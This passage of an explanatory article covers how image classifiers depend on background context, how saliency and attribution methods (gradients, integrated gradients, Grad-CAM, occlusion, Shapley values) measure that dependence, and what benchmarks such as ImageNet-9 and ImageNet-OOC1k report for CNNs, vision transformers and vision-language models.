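# Background Context, Small Objects and the Reliability of Saliency Maps in Image Classification

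## How an image classifier scores a picture and how saliency maps explain the score

An image classifier is a computer model that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "goldfish", "tennis ball" or "ambulance". Much of the research on classifiers uses ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose standard version has 1,000 classes and about 1.3 million training images. Each photograph's label names one object. The pixels of that object are the foreground, and all other pixels, including those of other objects, are the background, or context.

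A classifier receives the object and its background together as one array of numbers, and nothing in the array marks where the object ends, so its prediction can depend on either. To find out which, researchers often use saliency maps, which are heatmaps laid over the picture whose bright areas supposedly mattered most to the prediction. An attribution method produces each map by scoring every pixel or region for its part in the prediction. There are many such methods, and they compute different things. Researchers disagree about how accurate they are, and the disagreement is hard to follow without some of the arithmetic.

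### From pixels to logits

The older of the two common designs is the convolutional neural network (CNN). Each convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across its input and records how well the pattern at each position matches each filter. This produces one grid, called a feature map, per filter. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) then sets all negative values to zero, and a pooling step may shrink each grid by keeping only the largest value in each neighbourhood. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) examines a network whose first layer applies 96 filters to a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and whose fifth layer outputs 256 grids of 6 by 6 values. Further layers combine these 9,216 values into one raw score per class, called the class's logit.

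Early layers in this network respond to corners and edges, and later layers respond to dog faces or whole keyboards. Zeiler and Fergus also found a feature map in the fifth layer that responded to the grass in the background of a set of photographs that otherwise had little in common.

Many later CNNs, including the widely used ResNet-50, end more simply. They average each final feature map over all its positions and take a weighted sum of the averages. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, write out the logit of class $c$ for such a network, with $A^k_{ij}$ for the value of feature map $k$ at position $(i,j)$, $w^c_k$ for its learned weight and $Z$ for the number of positions:

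$$S_c=\sum_k w^c_k\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}$$

The right-hand form makes the role of the background plain. The logit is an average over positions, and a position on the lawn has the same standing as a position on the dog. If the dog covers 4 cells of a 14-by-14 grid, the other 192 cells enter the average too. (The cells are not sealed off from one another, since by the last layer each one draws on a wide area of the picture, so a "lawn" cell may carry some dog.)

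*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the newer design, the vision transformer (ViT). The model cuts the image into square patches. For example, a 224-by-224-pixel image gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The model turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a token, and adds a code for the patch's position. It then puts an extra token, which doesn't correspond to any patch, at the front of the sequence. In every layer, an operation called self-attention updates each token with a weighted mixture of all the tokens, so information can travel between any two parts of the image from the first layer on. After the last layer, the model keeps only the extra token, which serves as a summary of the image, and a final layer converts it into logits. Any background information in the summary token therefore contributes to the score.

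### From logits to confidence

Logits can take any value. To turn them into probabilities a classifier applies the softmax function:

$$p_c=\frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

The probability $p_c$ is the classifier's confidence in class $c$. The denominator sums over every class, so the confidence in one class depends on the logits of all the others.

Take a classifier with only three classes and a photograph of a duck on a lake. Suppose someone removes the lake and runs the picture again, with these results:

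| Class | Logit, full picture | Confidence | Logit, lake removed | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duck | 5 | 0.67 | 4.5 | 0.91 |
| Canoe | 4 | 0.24 | 2 | 0.08 |
| Dam | 3 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.01 |

Removing the lake raised the classifier's confidence in "duck" from 0.67 to 0.91, even though the duck logit fell. The water had added a little to the logit for "duck" and much more to the logits for "canoe" and "dam", so those two fell further when it was removed. A change in confidence therefore doesn't always reflect a change in the evidence for the class. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, met the same effect when they generated artificial images to typify a class. An image can reach a high probability for one class by lowering the scores of the others, so they maximised the logit instead.

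The logit also has a weakness. Adding 10 to all three logits leaves every confidence unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Part of the drop from 5 to 4.5 could therefore be a shift shared by all classes and unrelated to ducks. The safest practice is to report both the logit and the confidence, along with the logits of the closest rival classes.

### What training rewards

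Training adjusts the filters and weights to reduce a penalty called the cross-entropy loss, which is $-\log p_y$ for an image whose correct class is $y$. In the duck example, the loss is 0.41 with the lake and 0.09 without it. The loss depends on the label and the confidence, but not on which part of the picture produced that confidence. If ducks in the training set usually sit on water and few other classes do, training will strengthen a filter that responds to ripples because it lowers the loss.

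Researchers call such a cue a shortcut, or spurious feature. It predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of what the label means. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a highway behind cars. Ordinary training doesn't stop a model from relying on the highway alone, and the model may still score well on test photographs from the same source, because those have highways too. It fails only when the cars are somewhere else. Test accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which cue a classifier uses, which saliency maps are meant to show.

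### The main attribution methods

**Gradient.** The simplest method asks how much the logit would change if a pixel changed by a tiny amount. Simonyan and colleagues compute the derivative of the class logit with respect to every pixel value and keep the largest magnitude among the three colour channels:

$$M_{ij}=\max_{\text{colour}}\left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_{ij,\text{colour}}}\right|$$

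Computing the gradient takes only one backward pass through the network, but the gradient measures sensitivity to a tiny change, which is different from importance. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows this with the one-input network $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although setting $x$ back to 0 would reduce the output to 0. Similarly, when a classifier is already sure of a duck's beak, the gradient for the beak's pixels may be near zero even though the score depends on them.

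**SmoothGrad.** Gradient maps also tend to look like static. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, traced how the gradient of a single pixel varied between two images that a person could not tell apart, and found that it swung sharply. Their remedy is to add random noise to the picture $n$ times and average the gradient maps:

$$\hat M_c(x)=\frac1n\sum_{m=1}^{n}M_c(x+g_m),\qquad g_m\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

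Noise of 10 to 20 percent of the pixel range gave the clearest saliency maps, and using more than 50 samples improved them little. The maps still measure how the score responds to small pixel changes, but averaged over images close to the original.

**Integrated gradients.** Sundararajan and colleagues deal with the flat region by starting from a baseline image $x'$, usually all black, and fading in the real image step by step. They add up the gradients along the way:

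$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial S_c\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores sum to the difference between the outputs for the picture and the baseline, a property called completeness. In the one-input example, the method assigns the full 1 to $x$. So it measures an effect of removal, where removing an input means setting it to its baseline value. Because of the factor $(x_i-x'_i)$, a pixel that matches the baseline always scores zero. With a black baseline, a black ball on a white floor stays dark on the map even if the classifier depends on it entirely.

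**Guided backpropagation.** Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, changed the rule for sending the gradient signal $R$ backwards through a ReLU. The ordinary rule blocks the signal where the ReLU's input $a$ was negative. The guided rule also blocks it where the signal itself is negative:

$$R_{\text{below}}=\mathbf 1[a>0]\;\mathbf 1[R_{\text{above}}>0]\;R_{\text{above}}$$

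Here $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The maps are crisp, but Springenberg and colleagues note that the result is no longer a true gradient, so it doesn't measure the effect of either tiny changes or removal. The maps show roughly which pixels feed positive signals up the network. Selvaraju and colleagues found that the maps for "cat" and "dog" on the same photograph looked nearly identical.

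**Grad-CAM.** Their own method works on the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. It averages the gradient of the logit over each feature map to get a weight for that map, then adds up the weighted maps and drops negative values:

$$\alpha^c_k=\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha^c_kA^k\Big)$$

For a network that ends in averaging, the sum inside the brackets is the position-by-position breakdown of the logit given earlier, up to a constant factor. For other networks, it approximates such a breakdown. The sum is therefore closer to a measure of contribution than of sensitivity. The formula produces a coarse map (14 by 14 cells for some common networks, stretched to fit the picture), and its final ReLU hides any region that lowers the class's score.

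**Occlusion.** Zeiler and Fergus took the direct route. They slid a grey square over the picture and recorded the classifier's output at each position. For a region $r$ the score is

$$O_r=f(x)-f(x\text{ with }r\text{ covered})$$

where $f$ is a logit or a confidence. This is the effect of removing one region while everything else stays.

**Shapley values (SHAP).** Covering one region at a time misses cases where regions stand in for each other. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrow a solution from game theory, where Shapley values divide a payout among players who earned it together. The score of region $i$ is the average change in output when it joins a set $T$ of regions already present, taken over all the orders in which the regions could arrive:

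$$\phi_i=\sum_{T\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|T|!\,(|F|-|T|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(T\cup\{i\})-f(T)\big]$$

$F$ is the set of all regions. Lundberg and Lee prove that, within the broad family of methods that explain an output as a sum of scores, this is the only formula that meets three conditions: the scores sum to the output, absent features score zero, and a feature's score never falls when its contribution grows. With 196 patches there are $2^{196}$ sets to evaluate, so all practical versions rely on sampling or on simplifying assumptions. The formula also doesn't define $f(T)$ for a network that cannot accept an image with missing regions. Lundberg and Lee define it as the expected output given the regions that are present, which in practice means filling in the missing ones.

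*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) points out that these methods can disagree about the same network and picture. There is no consensus on which result is correct. Some of the disagreement is legitimate, because the methods measure different things.

### Why this class, or why this class and not that one

The choice between logit and confidence returns here, because any of these methods can explain either. Selvaraju and colleagues use the logit, whereas Sundararajan and colleagues state their method for an output between 0 and 1. For the gradient the difference takes one line of calculus:

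$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x}=p_c\Big(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}-\sum_k p_k\frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x}\Big)$$

The confidence map for a class is its logit map minus a weighted average of the logit maps for all classes, including that class. A lake pixel that raises "duck", "canoe" and "dam" by equal amounts is bright on the logit map and blank on the confidence map. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) distinguishes pointwise questions (why this class?) from contrastive ones (why this class rather than that one?). *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) concludes that working back from the softmax output gives a contrastive explanation, while working back from the logit does not.

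It is less clear how much this matters in practice. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that the gap between the two kinds of map shrinks as the number of classes grows, so it may be small for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The gap may still matter for a picture with two prominent objects, because nearly all the probability sits on two classes and the problem is effectively a two-class one.

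### Faithful and plausible

The usual terms for judging an explanation, "faithful" and "plausible", come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper about language models. A saliency map, like any other explanation, is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer, and plausible if people find it convincing. It can be one without the other. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because people have no reason to doubt it.

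When a classifier relies on the background, a faithful saliency map can look wrong. Smilkov and colleagues had no ground truth to compare their maps with, so they judged them partly by visual coherence, meaning that the highlights fall on the object and not on the background. If a classifier identifies ducks by water, a faithful map highlights the water and fails that test. Sundararajan and colleagues raise the same objection to scoring maps by how much of the highlighting falls inside a box drawn around the object. In one of their examples, integrated gradients highlighted both a cabbage butterfly and the leaf it sat on, and the leaf may well have contributed to the prediction. Smilkov and colleagues also concede that the scattered pixels in a gradient map, which look like noise, might be central to the network's decision.

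### Necessary and sufficient pixels

Saying that a classifier used certain pixels can mean that they were necessary, so removing them changes the answer, or that they were sufficient, so the answer stays the same when everything else is removed. Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball. The network classified the image as "pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but as "tennis ball" when the square hid the dog's face. The face was therefore necessary for the "pomeranian" classification, but the experiment didn't test whether it was sufficient.

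Zeiler and Fergus illustrated such drops with three photographs and took them as evidence that the network locates the object and doesn't just use its surroundings. In those pictures, the drops rule out a network that relies on context alone, but not one that needs the object and the context together.

Attribution scores often blur the distinction. Imagine two toy networks that each take two regions, with 1 for present and 0 for masked. One network needs both regions ($f=x_1x_2$), so each is necessary and neither is sufficient. The other is content with either one ($f=x_1+x_2-x_1x_2$), so each is sufficient and neither is necessary. With both regions present and a baseline of zero, the methods give each region these scores:

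| Method | Needs both regions | Needs either region |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Occlusion, one region at a time | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | ½ | ½ |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ |

Occlusion tests whether a network needs a region, so it gives zero to both of two regions when either one alone is enough for the answer. Integrated gradients and Shapley values divide the credit between the regions, and they give the same scores whether the network needs both regions or only one. If the regions are a duck and a lake, a network that needs both fails when the duck leaves the water, while a network that needs only one fails only when both are missing. A user could not tell from an integrated gradients or Shapley value map which of these networks they have.

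### Why masking is never neutral

Occlusion, Shapley values, integrated gradients and LIME all need replacement values to represent a missing part of a picture, because a CNN requires a value at every pixel. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's scores on many masked copies of one picture. The replacement might be black, grey, blur or noise. The classifier scores it along with the rest of the picture, though the training data probably included no photographs with a black square in them. Sundararajan and colleagues warned in 2017 that a score might drop after masking simply because the training data contained nothing like the masked picture.

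Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured the effect by blacking out 16-by-16-pixel patches of ImageNet photographs and classifying the results with a ResNet-50. When they blacked out a random half of each picture, the predictions concentrated on a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", which fit a grid of black squares better than they fit the photographs. The predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first. By the time a quarter of the picture was black, the new predictions were mostly unrelated to the original ones. A saliency map built from such tests therefore partly reflects how the network reacts to black squares.

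The fill colour also matters. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on the ResNet-50 with eight fill colours and compared the top-ranked regions for all 28 pairs of colours. Although the network and the photographs stayed the same, the explanations agreed barely more than random ones would. The bias can be more worrying in medical images. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) shows that masking unimportant regions can push predictions towards "healthy" while the tumour is still visible.

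Vision transformers (ViTs) take a picture as a set of patches, so an experimenter can remove part of it by leaving patches out, without filling the gap. Jain and colleagues found that a small ViT mostly kept its original answer even with large parts of the image removed this way, and when the answer changed, it moved to a related class. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives further examples in which ViTs classify the remaining patches correctly and a ResNet-50 gets the blacked-out versions wrong. Leaving patches out is a large improvement over filling them, but it probably isn't completely neutral. A partial set is unlike most of the input to a ViT trained on full sets of 196 patches. The remaining patches also carry their positions, which reveal the shape of the gap, so a duck-shaped gap could still be evidence of a duck.

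The usual remedy for CNNs is to retrain them on randomly masked pictures, so that black patches are no longer unusual inputs. This made the ResNet much steadier in Jain and colleagues' tests. But retraining produces a different network, so masking tests then describe that network, which may not rely on the background in the same way as the original. Experimenters can also avoid flat patches by filling the hole with generated scenery (inpainting) or by pasting the object onto another photograph's background to make a composite. These replacements look natural, but they add new content that supports some classes over others.

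## Changing the background behind an object: ImageNet-9 and ImageNet-OOC1k

Researchers can test how much a classifier depends on the background by keeping the object and replacing everything around it. A classifier that uses only the object should do equally well on the new picture. Two datasets of composite images apply this test to ImageNet photographs. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) built ImageNet-9 in *Noise or Signal*, and researchers still use it as a benchmark. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) built ImageNet-OOC1k in *How Far Is Too Far?* and graded each background by how far it is from the object's usual one.

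### ImageNet-9 and the BG-gap

Xiao and colleagues merged 370 ImageNet classes into nine broad ones: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Each has 5,045 training images and 450 test images. ImageNet supplies a box around the object in many of its photographs, and an algorithm called GrabCut traced the object's outline inside the box. With these, Xiao and colleagues made seven altered versions of the collection:

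| Version | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Only-BG-B | Black box | Original |
| Only-BG-T | Box filled with copies of the background | Original |
| No-FG | Black silhouette | Original |
| Only-FG | Original | Black |
| Mixed-Same | Original | From another image of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | Original | From an image of a random class |
| Mixed-Next | Original | From the next class in a fixed order |

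Their main measure is the BG-gap:

$$\text{BG-gap}=\text{accuracy on Mixed-Same}-\text{accuracy on Mixed-Rand}$$

Both sets consist of pasted objects, so whatever harm the pasting does should largely cancel out. What remains is the effect of the background's class. Here are the results for two copies of ResNet-50, one trained on all of ImageNet and one only on photographs from the nine classes:

| Test set | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
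|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Mixed-Same | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Mixed-Rand | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| **BG-gap** | **6.0 points** | **14.3 points** |
| Background only (Only-BG-T) | 17.8% | 43.6% |

Across all the architectures in the study, the BG-gap was 6 to 14 points for networks trained on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points for those trained on the nine classes.

The two ResNet-50s do about equally well on random backgrounds, but the nine-class network does 7.6 points better on Mixed-Same. Its larger BG-gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it is more fragile. It either gains more from a suitable background or loses less to the pasting, and we can't tell which from the BG-gap. Xiao and colleagues could not fully explain why training on ImageNet shrinks the gap. Training on 144 narrow classes instead of nine broad ones reduced the gap by 2.3 points, and adding more images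 hardly changed it.

The background carries a lot of information about the label. Xiao and colleagues trained networks on pictures without objects, and these networks classified 40 to 50 percent of the original photographs correctly, compared with 11 percent for guessing. Networks trained on ordinary photographs may learn less from backgrounds. The last row of the table is better evidence about them, since it covers two such networks. From backgrounds alone, the one trained on the nine classes classifies 43.6 percent of images correctly, and the one trained on ImageNet only 17.8 percent.

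For 87.5 percent of objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the classifier predict the background's class. This is a worst-case figure, because an object counts even if only one background has this effect. Single backgrounds were much less effective. The most effective insect background made the classifier label 52 percent of non-insect objects as "insect", and most backgrounds changed far fewer predictions.

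The other figure, that 35 percent of images need their background, is the share of images that the network classifies correctly in the original but misclassifies when the same object is on a random background. The network scored 86.0 percent on the originals, 73.8 percent on Mixed-Same, where the new background comes from the right class, and 53.6 percent on Mixed-Rand, where it is random. So 12 of the 32 points it lost on Mixed-Rand were also lost on Mixed-Same. The 35 percent figure doesn't account for this loss, and probably overstates how many images need their background.

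Xiao and colleagues also tried to remove the dependence by training on Mixed-Rand, where the background is unrelated to the label. Accuracy on Mixed-Rand rose from 53.6 to 71.5 percent, and accuracy on backgrounds alone fell to about 15 percent, close to guessing. Accuracy on the original photographs also fell, from 86.0 to 73.2 percent. Part of that drop may come from training on rough cutouts rather than from losing context. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) describes a method that produces cleaner training pictures. A detector separates the objects from their backgrounds, a generative model fills the holes, and the program recombines objects and backgrounds at random.

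### Classifying the background alone

Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2017), in *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, blacked out the object's bounding box in ImageNet pictures and trained AlexNet, an early CNN, on what remained. It reached 14.4 percent accuracy on 1,000 classes, where chance is 0.1 percent. An AlexNet trained on ordinary photographs reached only 3.8 percent on the same pictures, which again shows that a network can learn more from backgrounds than it normally does.

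Zhu and colleagues then merged the classes into 127 and gave the task to volunteers. On backgrounds alone, AlexNet scored 41.7 percent and the volunteers 18.4 percent. On objects alone, the volunteers did better, scoring 81.3 percent to AlexNet's 75.3 percent. AlexNet had an advantage on backgrounds because it had trained on hundreds of thousands of pictures with black boxes in them. The size and shape of the boxes also hint at the object. To estimate how much this hint helps, Xiao and colleagues tested a network trained only on objects against black, with no backgrounds to learn from. It scored about 23 percent on their background-only pictures, twice the rate of guessing.

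In *Time for a Background Check!*, Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020) compared 32 networks on 31,801 ImageNet images. When they painted the object white, accuracy ranged from 0.9 percent for a small ResNet to 5.9 percent for a very large network trained on about a billion images. When they kept the object and replaced the background with white or a texture, every network got worse, but the stronger ones lost less accuracy. Xiao and colleagues found the same two trends, which are compatible because a stronger network extracts more from the background when the object is missing and more from the object when the background is unhelpful. Sehwag and colleagues warn that some of the background-only successes are due to labelling errors. For example, if only some of the ants in a picture have boxes, the others stay in the "background".

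A high score on backgrounds can also come from uneven class sizes. In *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification*, Dalal, Okonoda and colleagues (2026) trained four CNNs on each of eight datasets of crops, weeds and flowers, then tested them on small patches from the corners and centre of each picture. Average accuracy was above chance on six of the eight datasets. On DeepWeeds, a set of weed photographs with nine classes, it was 51.7 percent against a chance level of 11.1 percent. But when Dalal and colleagues gave every class the same number of test pictures, accuracy on DeepWeeds fell to about chance, because the networks had mostly been favouring common classes. On OpenSprayer, another weed dataset, accuracy stayed well above chance after the same correction, so the patches did carry information there. ImageNet-9 avoids the problem because its classes are all the same size.

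### How ImageNet-OOC1k grades the mismatch

In ImageNet-9, a background comes from either the object's own class or another class, so a wolf on a dog's background counts as the same kind of mismatch as a trombone on a dog's background. Bersch and colleagues instead used a scale for the degree of mismatch.

ImageNet-OOC1k was built from ImageNet-S, which provides precise outlines for objects in ImageNet's validation images. The objects were erased, an inpainting model filled the holes, and each result was checked by eye. This produced 1,137 empty scenes and a library of 12,321 cutout objects from 918 classes. The main experiment uses nearly 954,000 composites and 260 of the scenes, ten from each of 26 groups such as forests, roads and swimming pools. Each object takes up about half the picture's width or height and sits at a random position. Its brightness and colour are varied slightly, and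 it is sometimes tilted. None of these choices depends on how well the object suits the scene.

The scale comes from the classifiers themselves. A classifier's last layer holds a list of weights for each class, and two classes with similar weights respond to similar features. If $u_i$ is the list of weights for class $i$, the distance between classes $i$ and $j$ is one minus the cosine of the angle between their lists:

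$$D_{ij}=1-\frac{u_i\cdot u_j}{\lVert u_i\rVert\,\lVert u_j\rVert}$$

Bersch and colleagues computed these distances for five CNNs and five ViTs, put the distances on a common scale and averaged them across the ten networks. For each scene, they ranked the classes from nearest to farthest from the erased object's class. If the erased object was a jacamar, a tropical bird, other birds have low ranks and household objects have high ones.

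The scale therefore measures how different the new object is from the old one, and doesn't directly measure how odd it looks in the scene. For example, a squirrel would look natural on the jacamar's branch whatever its rank on the scale.

### Results for 35 models

Before mixing objects and scenes, Bersch and colleagues tested each separately. The models' accuracy was 12 to 16 points lower on objects against plain black, white or noisy backgrounds than on the original photographs. When shown only the scene with the object erased, six representative models predicted the object's class 13.3 percent of the time on average, compared with 0.1 percent by chance. About a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 classes nearest to the right one, compared with 2.9 percent when the researchers shuffled the labels.

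The 13.3 percent is well above the 0.9 to 5.9 percent that Sehwag and colleagues measured with white patches. The models and pictures differ, but the fill probably matters too. Jain and colleagues' masking experiments showed that a large white or black patch is itself evidence for some classes. Inpainting avoids this problem, but Xiao and colleagues decided against learned inpainting because such a model might fill a hole in a flower with an insect. Bersch and colleagues relied on visual inspection to catch cases like that.

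In the main experiment, accuracy fell steadily as the distance grew. All 35 models were less accurate at the 25 farthest ranks than at the 25 nearest, by 9 to 19 points and by 14.5 on average. The models included CNNs, ViTs and CLIP, which is trained to match pictures with captions. In a logistic regression on individual composites, the odds of a correct answer fell by about 4 percent for every 100 ranks.

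Accuracy declined steadily with distance when averaged over scenes, but in 76 of the 260 scenes it tended to rise. The sharpest declines were mostly in natural scenes, while flat or rising trends were more common in scenes with people, rooms or roads. Bersch and colleagues suggest that natural scenes create stronger expectations about what belongs in them, but they haven't tested this.

Because the scale comes from classifier weights, the experiment might only show that classifiers behave as their own weights imply. Bersch and colleagues checked this in several ways. Models from families that played no part in building the scale still declined by 13.3 points on average, compared with 15.4 for the models used to build it. They also built new scales from three networks that had learned their features without labels, with only a final layer trained on ImageNet's classes. The combined scale from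 those networks gave a decline of 12.0 points.

When distance was instead based on the visual similarity of example images, or on the number of steps between classes in the WordNet dictionary, accuracy fell and then rose again. Most models also recovered when distance was measured between class names using CLIP's text encoder. So the finding that recognition gets worse with dissimilarity applies to the dissimilarity a classifier learns when it has to tell classes apart, not to every kind.

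The classifier's last layer may explain the decline. Background features that raise the logit for "jacamar" also tend to raise the logits of classes with similar weights, so the background raises the logit for another bird pasted into the scene but not for a television. If so, we would expect some of the decline from any classifier whose features include the background. The decline is therefore good evidence of background use but weaker evidence about scenes that people would find strange.

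### Errors where the object was found but lost

A network may misclassify a composite because it never detected the object, or because it detected the object but the background outweighed it. Bersch and colleagues tried to separate these cases in ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, using 75,000 composites. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final classification layer to each of the 196 patch tokens to get a predicted class for every patch. They called an error "found-but-lost" if at least 20 patches predicted the object's class.

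ViT-B/16 classified 57.2 percent of the composites correctly. Found-but-lost errors occurred on 14.1 percent of the composites and made up about a third of all its mistakes. In 98.7 percent of these errors, the right class was among the model's top five, usually in second place. In the remaining errors, few or no patches predicted the object, and the right class was in the top five only 37 percent of the time. These remaining errors account for most of the decline in accuracy with distance, and found-but-lost errors account for a smaller part.

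In a typical success, the patches that predict the object's class spread across the grid until they number about 142, many more than the object covers. In found-but-lost cases, they stop at around 54. The summary token moves towards the object's class through most of the network, then away from it in the final layer.

Bersch and colleagues used this pattern to build a re-ranking probe. It swaps the model's first and second choices when three conditions hold:

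- The two logits differ by less than 1.
- In the second-to-last layer, the patches that predict the second choice form a tighter cluster than those that predict the first.
- The two classes are far apart on the distance scale, so that the probe doesn't swap one breed of dog for another.

The probe corrected 4,277 found-but-lost errors and 428 others but turned 456 correct answers into errors, for a net gain of 5.7 percentage points. This is an in-sample figure, because Bersch and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same 75,000 composites. Applying the same rule unchanged to four other transformers produced gains of 0.9 to 1.9 points. In the smallest of the four, the rule introduced more new errors than it corrected found-but-lost ones.

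The probe's results make it likely that the patches often still contain the information needed for the right answer, but they don't establish why the model fails to use it. The summary token is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because one of the four other transformers averages its patches instead of using a summary token and had a similar share of found-but-lost errors.

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, intervened inside the network instead of only inspecting it. They ran a classifier on a picture with a cue, such as a particular background, and on a matched picture without it. At one layer $l$, they took the internal values at the cue's location from the second run, put them into the first, and let the network finish. Their measure is the share of the cue's effect that this removes:

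$$W_l=\frac{S_c(\text{with cue})-S_c(\text{cue replaced at layer } l)}{S_c(\text{with cue})-S_c(\text{without cue})}$$

Here $S_c$ is the logit of the class the network predicted for the picture with the cue. In early layers $W_l$ is close to 1, so replacing the values at the cue's location removes nearly all of its effect. Later the cue's influence spreads to other positions, and eventually $W_l$ drops and stays low. Wang and Lu found this order in several datasets, mostly ones with planted background shortcuts. By the late layers, the values at the object's position can therefore contain evidence from the background. This matters for methods such as Grad-CAM, which locate evidence by its position in a late layer.

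### Could the pasting cause the drop?

Composites have rough edges, mismatched lighting and odd proportions. A classifier might do badly on them for those reasons, whatever the background.

ImageNet-9 supports this objection. The accuracy of the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet falls from 96.2 percent on the original photographs to 76.3 percent on random backgrounds (Mixed-Rand), a loss of 19.9 points. But 13.9 of those points are also lost on Mixed-Same, where the background comes from the right class. Comparing only the originals with Mixed-Rand would therefore give an effect more than three times the BG-gap. Some of the 13.9 points may still be a real effect of context, because one dog's background can differ a lot from another's. Pasting may also do more harm on random backgrounds, because a cutout dog with a rim of grass around it blends into another lawn but stands out against water. The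 BG-gap may therefore include some of the harm from pasting.

ImageNet-OOC1k compares composites with other composites, so pasting could explain the decline only if the pasting got worse as distance grew. Bersch and colleagues measured 18 properties of the composites, including the object's position, size and outline, and found almost no relation to distance (the largest correlation was 0.027). Differences in the size of the object's box, the biggest single contributor, accounted for about 0.4 points of the 14.5-point decline. They also measured the jumps in brightness and colour at the object's edge in a further sample of 30,000 composites. Adding these measurements to the regression left the slope practically unchanged.

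One control did reduce the effect, by allowing for the fact that some cutouts are harder to recognise than others on any background. With it, the typical slope shrank by about a third and the average drop went from 14.5 to 9.9 points. The smaller figure is the safer estimate of the background's effect, and the decline remained clear in all 35 models. Bersch and colleagues acknowledge that far-apart pairs may also match less well in lighting or viewpoint, which the controls can't rule out.

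### Measurements on multimodal models

Vision-language models learn from pictures paired with text, and their training pictures are far more varied than ImageNet's. They still depend on backgrounds. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) reports ImageNet-9 results for three encoders with the same transformer design and different training methods. For each one, the researchers froze the encoder and trained a simple classifier on its output using the original photographs:

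| Encoder | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | BG-gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 96.0% | 89.4% | 77.3% | 12.1 points |
| SigLIP | 96.4% | 89.4% | 78.4% | 11.1 points |
| LeVLJEPA | 97.0% | 91.0% | 79.8% | 11.3 points |

These gaps are about twice that of the 2020 ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, but they aren't strictly comparable. The simple classifier here learned only the nine classes, from photographs with their usual backgrounds, and the 2020 models trained on nine classes also had larger gaps, of 13 to 22 points. Those models are a fairer comparison, and the new encoders do slightly better than them.

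In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) tested four models that answer questions in words. They asked each model whether a given object was in a picture. On 50 questions about objects that suited the scene, the models scored between 96 and 100 on F1, a measure that counts both missed objects and false alarms against a model. Using the same pictures, they then asked about objects that were present but unexpected, such as a vehicle at a baseball field, and objects that were absent but plausible, such as a sheep in a field with a cow. Scores fell to around 60, and GPT-5 went from 100 to 61.

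The mismatch may not explain the whole drop. Li and colleagues attribute all of it to the mismatch because the pictures are the same, but the objects are different, and an unexpected vehicle behind a baseball game may also be small or partly hidden. On their larger benchmark of 2,000 questions, which deliberately focus on the smaller objects in each picture, the best of 18 models scored 79.6.

Context can also help some of these models and hurt others. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) compares object recognition in full scenes and with the background masked. LLaVA improved from 62 to 71 percent with the background masked, while InternVL fell from 91 to 76 percent. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) varies how well the object fits the scene and finds that the scene helps when the fit is good and distracts when it is poor. *Escaping the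 SpuriVerse* (2025) collects 124 misleading patterns from real pictures and finds that they mislead many of the 15 models it tests. Extra training on synthetic examples helped with patterns that were new to the models but lowered their overall performance.

### Context as legitimate evidence

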